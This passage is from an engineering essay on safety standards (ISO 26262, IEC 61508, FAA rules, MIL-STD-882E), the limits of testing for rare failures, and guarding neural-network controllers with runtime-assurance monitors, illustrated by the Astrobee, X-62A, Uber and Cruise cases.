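Suppose a driverless car's steering turns sharply by itself at 110 km/h. Someone could die (S3), the car spends a third of its time at such speeds (E4), and nobody can do much to prevent a crash (C3). These add up to 10, which gives a rating of ASIL D. If the car instead works in a town and uses fast roads for less than 1 per cent of its driving time, exposure falls to E2, the total falls to 8, and the rating for that situation falls to ASIL B. A severity-only rule would set the same requirement in both cases.

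Exposure describes how often the car is in the situation, not how often the steering fails. Engineers can therefore assign an ASIL without knowing any failure rates. They need the rates later, to show that the design is good enough. For ASIL D, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. For software, the standard specifies development methods instead of a target failure rate.

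Designers can also use ASIL decomposition to split a requirement between two independent parts of the system. If QM (ordinary quality management) counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the ratings of the two parts must add up to the original rating. ASIL D can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. With D plus QM, a network developed under QM could choose the steering angle while a conventional ASIL D limiter rejects dangerous angles. Two networks at ASIL B would be harder to justify, because both might make the same mistake. The target for random hardware failures stays the same after the split.

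ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls on machinery, uses a simpler method called a risk graph. An engineer makes three choices, each with two options, and arrives at a required performance level from a to e.

| Injury and exposure | Person can often avoid the harm | Person can hardly avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | b | c |
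| Serious injury, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | d | e |

If people work beside the warehouse robot all day and can hardly dodge it at 2 m/s, the function that prevents collisions needs level e. At 0.3 m/s, when the robot can only bruise a shin and people can step aside, the same function needs level b. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e fewer than one per 10 million. The standard also counts faults, because a control circuit that a single fault can disable cannot reach level e.

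### How a risk grade becomes a fault count

IEC 61508, the general electronics standard, starts with how much a safety function must reduce the risk. Suppose a machine without the function would injure someone once in 10 years, and the owner can tolerate one injury in 20,000 years. The function may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. This puts it in SIL 3, which covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for functions needed only occasionally.

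The standard then limits a design's SIL according to its hardware fault tolerance, which corresponds to N for hardware faults alone. The limit also depends on the safe failure fraction, the share of hardware failures that are harmless or caught by self-tests. For complex parts such as microprocessors, the limits are as follows.

| Safe failure fraction | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
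| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A designer who needs SIL 3 must provide N = 2 if the safe failure fraction is 85 per cent, N = 1 if it is 95 per cent, and N = 0 if it is 99 per cent. Better self-tests can therefore replace two spare computers. Under the space station rule, a supplier could not make this substitution.

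The trade is reasonable for a processor whose self-tests catch most of its failures. It doesn't address a learned controller's mistakes. The safe failure fraction covers only hardware, so a computer that detects every memory fault could still run a network that steers toward a pedestrian.

### Rules that use both

NASA requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure (N = 1) without a catastrophic event, and safety analysis can raise that minimum. This is less strict than the station's N = 2, but the spacecraft must also meet limits on the probability of losing the crew, with a stated degree of certainty. Meeting those limits is not enough to show that the spacecraft is safe, because the calculations depend on assumptions. According to NASA's *HR-34*, the spacecraft must also survive an operator's accidental action after any single system failure.

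The main structure and the walls of pressure vessels are exempt from the minimum if they meet approved standards and safety margins. For other hazards that redundancy can't control, designers need the agreement of NASA's technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center. Because these are senior people outside the project, designers can't easily get the minimum lowered.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, goes further in joining the two approaches. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised section 25.1309, the rule for large aircraft. The table combines the rule's requirements with the numerical limits in the FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*.

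| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | No |

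Manufacturers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". If they can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one. The count protects passengers if someone has badly underestimated a failure rate. The probability limit rules out redundancy made of poor parts, as in the machine with three unreliable brakes, which would pass the count.

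The FAA at first required aircraft to withstand any single fault. As designers added more systems that could cause a crash, the agency worried that the total risk would grow, and in 1982 it introduced numerical probabilities to supplement engineering judgement. It still regards a calculation alone as generally too uncertain to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. The single-fault rule still applies, with a few exceptions, including failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them to happen.

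Hidden failures can make a count misleading. If a backup pump seized last month and no warning light came on, an aircraft designed for N = 1 is flying with N = 0. The FAA tightened its rule for catastrophes that result from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The probability of the hidden failure may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once it has occurred, the chance of the catastrophe may not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 100 million per flight hour, which is ten times too high for a catastrophic event, so the manufacturer has to do better than at least one of them.

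### Losing the driver

Risk-based ratings often assume that a person can step in. Suppose a fault makes a lane-keeping system steer a car gently towards the next lane. An attentive driver can easily hold the wheel straight, so the fault rates C1. With S3 and E4, the total is 8 and the system needs ASIL B. If the car has no driver and the traffic alongside can't move away in time, the same fault rates C3. The total becomes 10 and the system needs ASIL D, although the motor and software haven't changed.

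Removing the driver removes most of the controllability credit, because the driver is usually the only person who can correct the car. A passenger in the back seat cannot steer, and a cyclist beside the car may have no room to move away. Some credit can remain if other people have enough time to react, as they did with the slow road-works truck.

Removing pilots has a similar effect. When an aircraft's safety depends on the crew's response to a failure, the FAA wants evidence that pilots will notice the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognizable and the workload acceptable, the analysis can assume that the crew corrects the problem. An aircraft without pilots needs equipment to do this. Because that equipment can also fail, it must be included in the fault count and the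 probability calculation.

The FAA's severity classes also depend partly on the crew's workload. A failure that two pilots can correct with ten minutes of hard work may be classed as only major. The same failure could be catastrophic if there are no pilots and no automatic response to correct it.

### Grading software without a failure rate

The aircraft rules assign probabilities to hardware failures but not to mistakes in software. The FAA defines an error as an incorrect action by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. A gap in a network's training data fits this definition, so it would not get a failure rate of its own.

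The FAA considers exhaustive testing of complex systems impossible or impractical, so manufacturers may instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors. These activities must be more rigorous where a malfunction could do more harm. The requirement for software therefore depends on severity alone, even under a rule that sets a probability limit of 1 in a billion. Development assurance suits learned controllers poorly because it depends on complete and correct requirements, which learned controllers lack.

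MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, also does not use failure rates for software. It combines the severity of an accident with how much control the software has over the hardware to give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
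| Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, and there are several independent protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A network that drives a vehicle with no driver and no guard is autonomous, so its index for a fatal crash is 1. Adding one guard that has time to act makes the network semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1. To reach 2, the vehicle needs several independent protections, and the network must not be able to complete a dangerous command by itself. The index would be 3 if the network only advised a human driver.

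An index of 1 requires developers to analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to carry out in-depth safety tests. They can test a network thoroughly, but when they read its code they will mostly find long series of multiplications. If they leave required work incomplete, the standard treats the remaining risk as high, and a senior official has to decide whether to accept it. Developers therefore don't have to invent a failure rate, but they may never be able to meet all the requirements for an autonomous network.

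### Testing for rare failures

A learned controller would fit a risk-based scheme much better if engineers could measure its failure rate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software errors occur at random because the inputs arrive at random. This gives even a frozen network a failure rate, though it doesn't wear out and normally gives the same output for the same input. The rate therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the software. A network that makes one dangerous mistake per million hours on dry roads might make one per hundred hours in snow.

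Suppose dangerous mistakes occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, engineers need a test without failures that is long enough to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

*T* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one in a billion per hour, this comes to about 3 billion hours without a dangerous mistake.

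| Target per hour | Where a similar target applies | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 machines running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Major aircraft failure | 300,000 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1 million | Performance level d | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | Hazardous aircraft failure | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million | ASIL D hardware | 300 million | 34 years |
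| 1 in 1 billion | Catastrophic aircraft failure | 3 billion | 340 years |

One dangerous mistake during the test would raise the 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. The figures also assume that the machines meet the same conditions in testing as in service, and that somebody notices every mistake.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered a target ten times stricter, a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testing one computer, it would take more than a million years on average to see the first failure. Testing 10,000 computers would shorten this to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that test budgets rarely cover more than ten. If the software reads ten inputs per second, it can make only one error in about 360 trillion inputs to meet the target.

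They also examined whether developers could fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug tends to cause failures less often than the ones already fixed, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. The extrapolation also assumes that every fix makes the program more reliable, which retraining a network does not guarantee.

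Fleets of robots and cars can collect evidence faster than Butler and Finelli's test laboratory. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would accumulate 3 billion hours in about eight years. But most of that evidence would arrive after the public had been exposed to the risk.

Simulation can provide it sooner. A company with 100,000 simulators running at ten times normal speed would need about four months. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for slow systems, but point out that testers must also check whether every answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For a car, the simulated pedestrians must also behave like real ones. If no simulated child runs out from behind an ice cream van, billions of simulated hours provide little evidence about that danger.

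Road tests can verify less demanding targets. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car causes no more deaths than that, its maker would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in two years. At an average of 30 mph, the target is one death per 3.3 million hours, which is 300 times less strict than the aircraft limit.

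Other researchers also distinguish between modest and extreme claims. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014) comes closest to a rebuttal. He argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He doubts that standards will demand such figures, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

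Engineers can also combine a modest test result with a guard simple enough to check thoroughly. Suppose about 30,000 failure-free hours of testing support a rate of one dangerous command per 10,000 hours for the network, and engineers put the chance of any design flaw in the guard at 1 in 1,000. Even if a flawed guard missed every dangerous command, the combined estimate would be one accident per 10 million hours, leaving aside hardware failures. The 1 in 1,000 figure is the weak point because it comes from judgement and proof instead of a long test. It is easier to defend for a guard that compares two numbers than for a network with millions of parameters.

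A rough failure rate for the network is useful even when severity sets the number of faults the robot must tolerate. Suppose a robot has two independent guards, each of which fails to block 1 dangerous command in 1,000. If the network issues such a command every 100 hours, one gets past both guards every 100 million hours on average. If it issues one every hour, one gets past them every million hours, or 100 times as often, even though the robot has the same number of guards. Severity is the safer basis for deciding how many guards the robot needs, and tests of the network can show how reliable each guard has to be.

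## Guarding a learned controller instead of trusting it

Engineers who can't establish how often a network makes dangerous mistakes can stop relying on it for safety. They assume that the learned controller may send any command the actuators accept, at any moment, and they design the rest of the machine to prevent harm anyway. The guards must meet the whole fault tolerance requirement without counting on the network, so a good test record for the network does not reduce the number of faults the machine must survive.

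For the warehouse robot, a command to drive into someone then counts as an ordinary event, not as one of the two faults the robot must tolerate (N = 2). The robot therefore needs three independent guards against that command, so that one still works if any two fail. With these guards, the team can train the network however it likes without proving that the network is safe.

### Why the network gets no credit

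Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, compare three ways to make a system dependable: avoiding faults, tolerating them, and recovering after a failure. Makers of aircraft software rely mainly on avoiding faults, which requires understanding why the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for neural networks, because training sets the parameters and nobody can explain in detail what those parameters do. Recovery is suitable only where some failures are acceptable. That leaves fault tolerance for a machine that could kill someone, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the network with simpler devices that engineers understand.

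Testing also gives stronger evidence of reliability when engineers understand the design. If all they know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* without failing. If they have also examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10*n* hours without a failure. Running ten copies of a guard for 1,000 hours each, or 10,000 hours in total, without a failure could therefore support 100,000 hours of service, which might cover a small fleet's first year. A first year without failures would then support a larger fleet in the second. A neural network could pass the same test, but nobody could justify 95 per cent confidence that it contains no faults. The safety researcher Philip Koopman points out that early users bear more of the risk under this scheme. Bloomfield and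 Rushby agree, but argue that the risk is tolerable from the start.

Engineers already treat purchased software of unknown origin in much the same way. F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, also endorses guarding complex functions with conventional components.

Other engineers would rather assure the network itself. In the version that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance, developers plan and document checks on the training data, the training process and the trained model to show that they have found and corrected errors in what the network learned. Supporters can point out that a guard prevents only the harm it can detect, and that someone still has to show that the network works as intended.

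Mathematical proof would be a stronger reason to give a network credit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force research programme on satellites, in which the team worked with Stanford researchers on proofs about a network that docks one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. They wanted to prove that the spacecraft would eventually dock from any starting point in a bounded region and would never arrive too fast. A network like this needs only a few numbers as input, such as position and speed, while a car's network takes in millions of pixels. Bloomfield and Rushby report that techniques for guaranteeing a network's robustness have not scaled to a car's object detector. Even a robust detector could be wrong about what is in front of the car, because robustness means only that small changes in an image don't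 change the answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from giving the network no credit to giving it full credit. They expect many real machines to fall in between, so they do not reject work on the network. Where a machine should fall on the spectrum depends largely on whether a guard can detect the danger without using a network of its own.

### How a guard takes over

A guarded machine repeats the following steps many times a second:

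1. The network proposes a command for each actuator.
2. A monitor measures the machine's position and speed, preferably with its own sensors, and predicts where the command would take it.
3. A switching rule passes the command on if the machine would stay safe, and rejects it otherwise.
4. After a rejection, a backup controller sends its own command, such as "brake to a standstill".
5. A limiter on each actuator cuts any excessive command down to the maximum allowed, whichever controller sent it.

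This combination of a complex controller, a simple backup and a switch between them is called the Simplex architecture. Aerospace engineers usually call the general method runtime assurance. A safety cage is a simpler guard that keeps commands or positions within fixed bounds, such as the caps on the warehouse robot's speed and the truck's steering angle.

The switching rule has to act before any harm occurs. A robot that is 10 cm from someone and moving at 2 m/s has not hit anyone yet, but no brake can save the situation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give an exact condition that allows for this. Let *x* be the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and let *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 mean that it is within its limits. Let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be the state it reaches if the backup controller takes over at *x* and runs for *t* seconds. Let *B* be a set of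 states in which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A state *x* belongs to the safe set *S* if

- *h*(*φ*(*t*, *x*)) ≥ 0 for every *t* from 0 to *T*, and
- *φ*(*T*, *x*) is in *B*.

*S* is the set of states from which the backup can bring the machine to a safe state within *T* seconds without breaking a limit on the way. The switching rule accepts a command only if the machine will still be in *S* at the next check.

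For the warehouse robot, *B* is standing still, and the limit is not touching the person ahead. Suppose the robot travels at speed *v*, its brakes slow it at a rate *a*, and a delay *τ* passes between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. The distance *d* to the person must then satisfy

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the robot covers 0.4 m before the brakes engage and 1 m while braking. The guard must therefore brake when the person is 1.4 m away, whatever the network has commanded. At 0.3 m/s, the robot would stop within about 8 cm.

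No term in this formula describes the network, so engineers can check the guard without understanding the controller behind it. They do need accurate values for the terms it contains. If oil on the floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2.4 m to stop. The formula also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop on a clean floor, so the guard would have to act when the person is about 3.3 m away.

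A sudden switch to full braking can throw a crate off the robot's arm or startle a pilot. Singletary and colleagues therefore blend the two commands:

*command* = (1 − *λ*) × *proposed* + *λ* × *backup*

The backup's weight *λ* equals *e*^(−*βm*), where *m* is the remaining margin and *β* is a positive constant. Suppose *β* is 2 per metre, and *m* is the distance to the person beyond the 1.4 m needed for stopping. The backup's weight is 0.14 with 1 m to spare, 0.61 with 25 cm, and 1 with nothing to spare, which gives the backup complete control. As the machine moves away from the limit, control returns smoothly to the network.

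### Where the standards put the network

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. The same kind of network can face very different requirements in the first two uses. If a network recognizes people in camera images and triggers a robot's brake, it is part of a safety function and has to be as dependable as that function requires. If it only drives the robot and laser scanners trigger the brake, the scanners have to be dependable enough to protect people from the network's mistakes.

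TR 5469 follows the order of priorities in IEC 61508, which is to make the design inherently safe first, then add guards and protective devices, and finally give users information. It covers only AI used for the second step. It sorts AI technology into classes by how far it could comply with existing safety standards, and into usage levels by its final effect on the system. For example, a network that chooses how to stack crates would present less risk than one that decides when to brake.

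The technical report gives information, while its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, sets requirements. The German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, lists requirements for the same three uses, and its British counterpart, BSI, reports no change of scope. The series was unfinished in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April.

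### Training with a guard

Hobbs and colleagues added a guard to networks that move one spacecraft around another to inspect it. The networks had learned through reinforcement learning, trying actions in simulation and receiving rewards for good results. The guard enforced 14 constraints at once, covering the spacecraft's motion, power, temperature and relation to other objects. It satisfied most of the constraints by making small adjustments to the network's commands. That method didn't suit some constraints, such as the limit on fuel use, so the guard switched to a backup for those.

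The team also compared ways of including the guard in training. The guard could steer a network towards safe and successful behaviour, but unless training penalized the guard's interventions, the network came to depend on it in risky situations and did not learn to behave safely by itself. A network trained with the guard but without this penalty may therefore send more dangerous commands than one trained without the guard.

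An engineer who doesn't count the network as a safeguard has already assumed that it will issue dangerous commands, so the fault count stays the same. But if it issues them more often, the guards have more chances to miss one. Penalizing interventions during training reduces that risk, although engineers still have to measure how often the guards intervene in service.

### A flying robot on the space station

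On 27 May 2025, a learned controller flew Astrobee, a free-floating robot, aboard the International Space Station. Astrobee is a cube about 30 cm wide that moves with electric fans. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) of the US Naval Research Laboratory report what they believe was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-floating robot in space. They trained a network in simulation to move the robot to a target position and orientation. On the station, the network's force and torque commands replaced those of NASA's usual controller.

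The robot completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including two attempts to dock. During the first attempt, its position error exceeded a threshold, so the software switched from the network to NASA's controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked even though the ground had lost its signal.

The trial used the Simplex arrangement in orbit, with a position threshold as the switching rule and NASA's controller as the backup, although Chapin and colleagues don't use that name. It supports the method only modestly because it included a single rescue. The team couldn't determine the cause of the failure but suspects that the robot misjudged its own position. If so, the monitor and the backup may have relied on the same faulty estimate as the network. The small robot also had an easy safe state, since it could hold still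 in the cabin.

The network drifted and rotated more than NASA's controller but stayed within the robot's success limits. Chapin and colleagues hope that training across many simulated conditions will eventually make learned controllers more robust than conventional ones. They leave safety guarantees for the network to future research.

### A fighter jet under learned control

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported no major problems, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in simulation. The controllers later flew simulated dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough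 in aerospace machine learning*.

While the networks flew the aircraft, safety pilots on board could disengage them independently. The aircraft also kept its existing safety trips, which disengage experimental software when the aircraft passes set limits. A safety pilot told The Air Current that the team left the trips unchanged because it was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". He said each test carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

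The pilots never had to take control during the dogfights, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they could have done so in time. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance that takes just over a second to cover at that speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the first simulations had no rule to stop the networks from overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before the live flights.

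Singletary and colleagues tested their blending guard on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a network. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force on the aircraft and its crew, in multiples of gravity). This is a reasonable test for the "no credit" position, which assumes that a controller may send the worst command available. The team flew 14 test points in five flights and reports that all 14 succeeded.

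| Limit | How the guard enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Cut off any command outside the range | Measured load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Blended the pilot's command with the backup's | Aircraft stayed within the limits but bounced gently near them |
| A boundary on the map (geofence) | Blended in a level turn away from the boundary | Aircraft turned and flew along the boundary |

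The load factor overshot its limit because the guard limited the command, not the aircraft's movement. The controls went slightly past the command, although the designers had assumed they would follow it with a simple lag. An engineer can allow for this by setting the command limit a little inside the true limit.

Some tests also led to rapid losses of speed. The guard did not limit airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting the aircraft's pitch angle and its angle to the oncoming air in future. The guard could keep a pilot out of forbidden airspace without preventing a danger it had not been set up to guard against. The lead author also runs 3Laws, a company that commercializes this research, so tests by an independent team would be valuable.

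These trials tested the learned controller and the new guard separately. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation that combined them, in which a guard steered a simulated X-62A flown by a trained network away from another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) identifies safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test of the two together, with a safety pilot ready to take control. Some tests of the guard in that flight test would use a scripted controller instead of the network.

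### When the guard also has to see

A geofence is easy to guard because conventional navigation equipment can measure the aircraft's position. Guarding a driverless car against hitting pedestrians is harder because recognizing pedestrians is one of the main reasons for using a network. If the guard relies on the network's own perception system to detect people, it will miss everyone that the system misses.

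A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times before changing to a bicycle, then "unknown", then a bicycle again. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the software never determined which way she was moving. Even a perfect guard would have had no path to check if it relied on the same software to predict her path.

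They compare several ways to arrange guards around a network that both perceives the world and chooses actions. The main differences are as follows.

| Arrangement | Can engineers strongly assure safety? |
|---|---|
| Network alone | No |
| Guard that uses the network's perception | No, because one missed pedestrian defeats both |
| Guard with conventional sensors and software | Yes, for the hazards it can detect, but it may brake abruptly and often |
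| Both guards together | Yes, for the same hazards, and the first guard makes abrupt braking rarer |

A guard with conventional sensors doesn't have to identify an object to avoid it. A laser scanner can detect something solid 1.4 m ahead, and the robot should stop whether it is a child or a chair. But on the road, stopping for whatever is ahead doesn't prevent every kind of crash. A US study sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, and automatic emergency braking mainly addresses those in which a car hits something in front of it. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with side-on collisions at junctions.

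Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the car several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. One could use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and another could look further ahead on a motorway and slow the car earlier. A separate device, as dependable as the guards, would have to recognize which conditions apply. Designers can also simplify the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own fenced track so that it does not have to recognize cyclists.

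Some guards use cameras despite these difficulties. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports flight tests of a guard that detects other aircraft by vision alone and steers away from them, at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h. At that speed the gap shrinks by 40 m every second, so early detection is important. The tests show that such a guard can work, but they are far too few to show that it has a very low failure rate. An engineer who relies on it must give its perception some credit, which the "no credit" position was meant to avoid.

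Guarding a learned controller therefore works best where simple, direct measurements are enough, such as those of speed, force, altitude and location. For a car in a city, conventional guards can meet part of the requirement, but the rest depends on learned perception, which nobody yet knows how to assure.

### False alarms

A guard can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the network sends one dangerous command every 10,000 hours, and the guard reacts to a harmless object, such as a drifting plastic bag, once every 100 hours. The guard will then make about 100 unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. In the warehouse, an unnecessary stop only blocks an aisle, but on a motorway it could cause a rear-end collision.

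The assignment therefore needs an entry for "guard intervenes when not needed", rated by the severity of the harm the intervention could cause. If sudden braking can kill someone, no single fault must be able to make the brake guard cause it. Adding guards makes this harder because each is another source of false alarms, just as each blocking device in series made the warehouse robot's drive more likely to fail to move.

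Nuclear power stations reduce the problem by using layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards an unsafe state, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Operators assure only the shutdown system to the highest level, and the limitation system makes costly shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same structure for cars. If the network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box, it may plan to drive over the object, and the emergency guard would then brake hard at the last moment. A second safety system, which might itself use AI, could treat the object as an unknown obstacle and change lanes earlier. Engineers don't have to claim high reliability for this second system, because the emergency guard still protects the car if it fails.

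Developers can also train the network to avoid situations that would trigger the guard. This sometimes means taking a slower but equally safe route, or leaving a larger gap than the network would otherwise need.

Singletary and colleagues faced a similar compromise on the X-62A. The guard began to act fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced when the pilot kept pushing against it. Giving the backup more authority near the floor would reduce the bouncing but also the pilot's control, which the team preferred to preserve. There would be less reason to preserve the authority of a learned controller that receives no safety credit. However, a controller that often disagrees with its guard may still be too unreliable to be useful.

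### When stopping is not safe

The safe-set condition depends on *B*, the states in which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre. The turn takes the aircraft back towards airspace it has just left, but it requires a working engine, working controls and enough speed. If any of these is lost, the manoeuvre may be impossible, and the calculation of *S* no longer holds. The equipment the backup uses therefore has to be fail-operational and have its own entries in the assignment.

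Even when a car can stop, stopping may create danger. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car that halts in front of a fire engine may be in no danger itself, but it delays help for people in a burning building.

Moving out of the way can be worse, as a crash in the same city showed in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then dragged her several yards as it tried to pull over. Cruise stated in its recall notice to the US road safety regulator that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and therefore pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise lost its permission to operate in San Francisco, though Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response to the crash probably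 contributed.

Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor collision, because it clears the road for other traffic. In this case a pedestrian was under the car, and pulling over added to her injuries. The backup manoeuvre had its own catastrophic failure mode, "car moves when a person is underneath", which needs the same N as running someone over. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. But engineers didn't need to predict the exact accident to require the car to stay still after any collision until something independent of its main perception, such as a sensor under the floor or a person watching remotely, had confirmed that it was clear to move.

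A rule like that can also be dangerous, because a car that waits for confirmation on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a remote operator may take too long to answer. If no single response is safe in every situation, the guard has to identify the situation, which again requires perception. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by restricting where the car drives, for example to slow streets where it can stop and wait without much danger. Where they can't, a guard can still reduce the harm a network does, but engineers can't claim the full fault tolerance number because the machine has no safe state.

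## Hazards that arise without any fault

A guard can injure someone while doing what its designers intended. Suppose a household robot is carrying a bowl of hot soup when a child runs in front of it. A laser scanner detects the child, the guard overrides the network, and the brakes stop the robot in time. But the soup keeps moving, spills over the rim and scalds the child, even though every part has met its specification. Two more guards wouldn't help, because they would brake just as hard.

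The example is adapted from *ARGOS* (2026), by Chen, Li and colleagues, which presents a method for listing the hazards of robots that take open-ended instructions. In Stolte and colleagues' notation, *o(f)* ≥ 0 has to hold for every combination of N faults or fewer, including no faults at all. Strictly, the soup robot doesn't meet this requirement even for N = 0. In practice, engineers start from a list of faults and check what happens after one or two of them, so they can easily overlook hazards that arise without any fault.

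### Reliable parts in an unsafe machine

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argues that engineers should look for hazards in the whole system instead of in its parts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarizes her work in seven lessons. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A robot that breaks down every week is still safe if it always stops harmlessly, while the soup robot could run for years without a breakdown and still scald someone.

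Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst conditions in the surroundings. The soup robot's designer can't stop children from running, but can prevent the robot from carrying an open bowl so fast that it might have to brake hard. Under this definition, that state is a hazard whether the robot got into it because a speed sensor broke or because nobody had considered that soup could spill.

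Dobbe gives the example of a 2016 crash in Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway, and the driver died. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path. The design also allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods.

### The four steps of STPA

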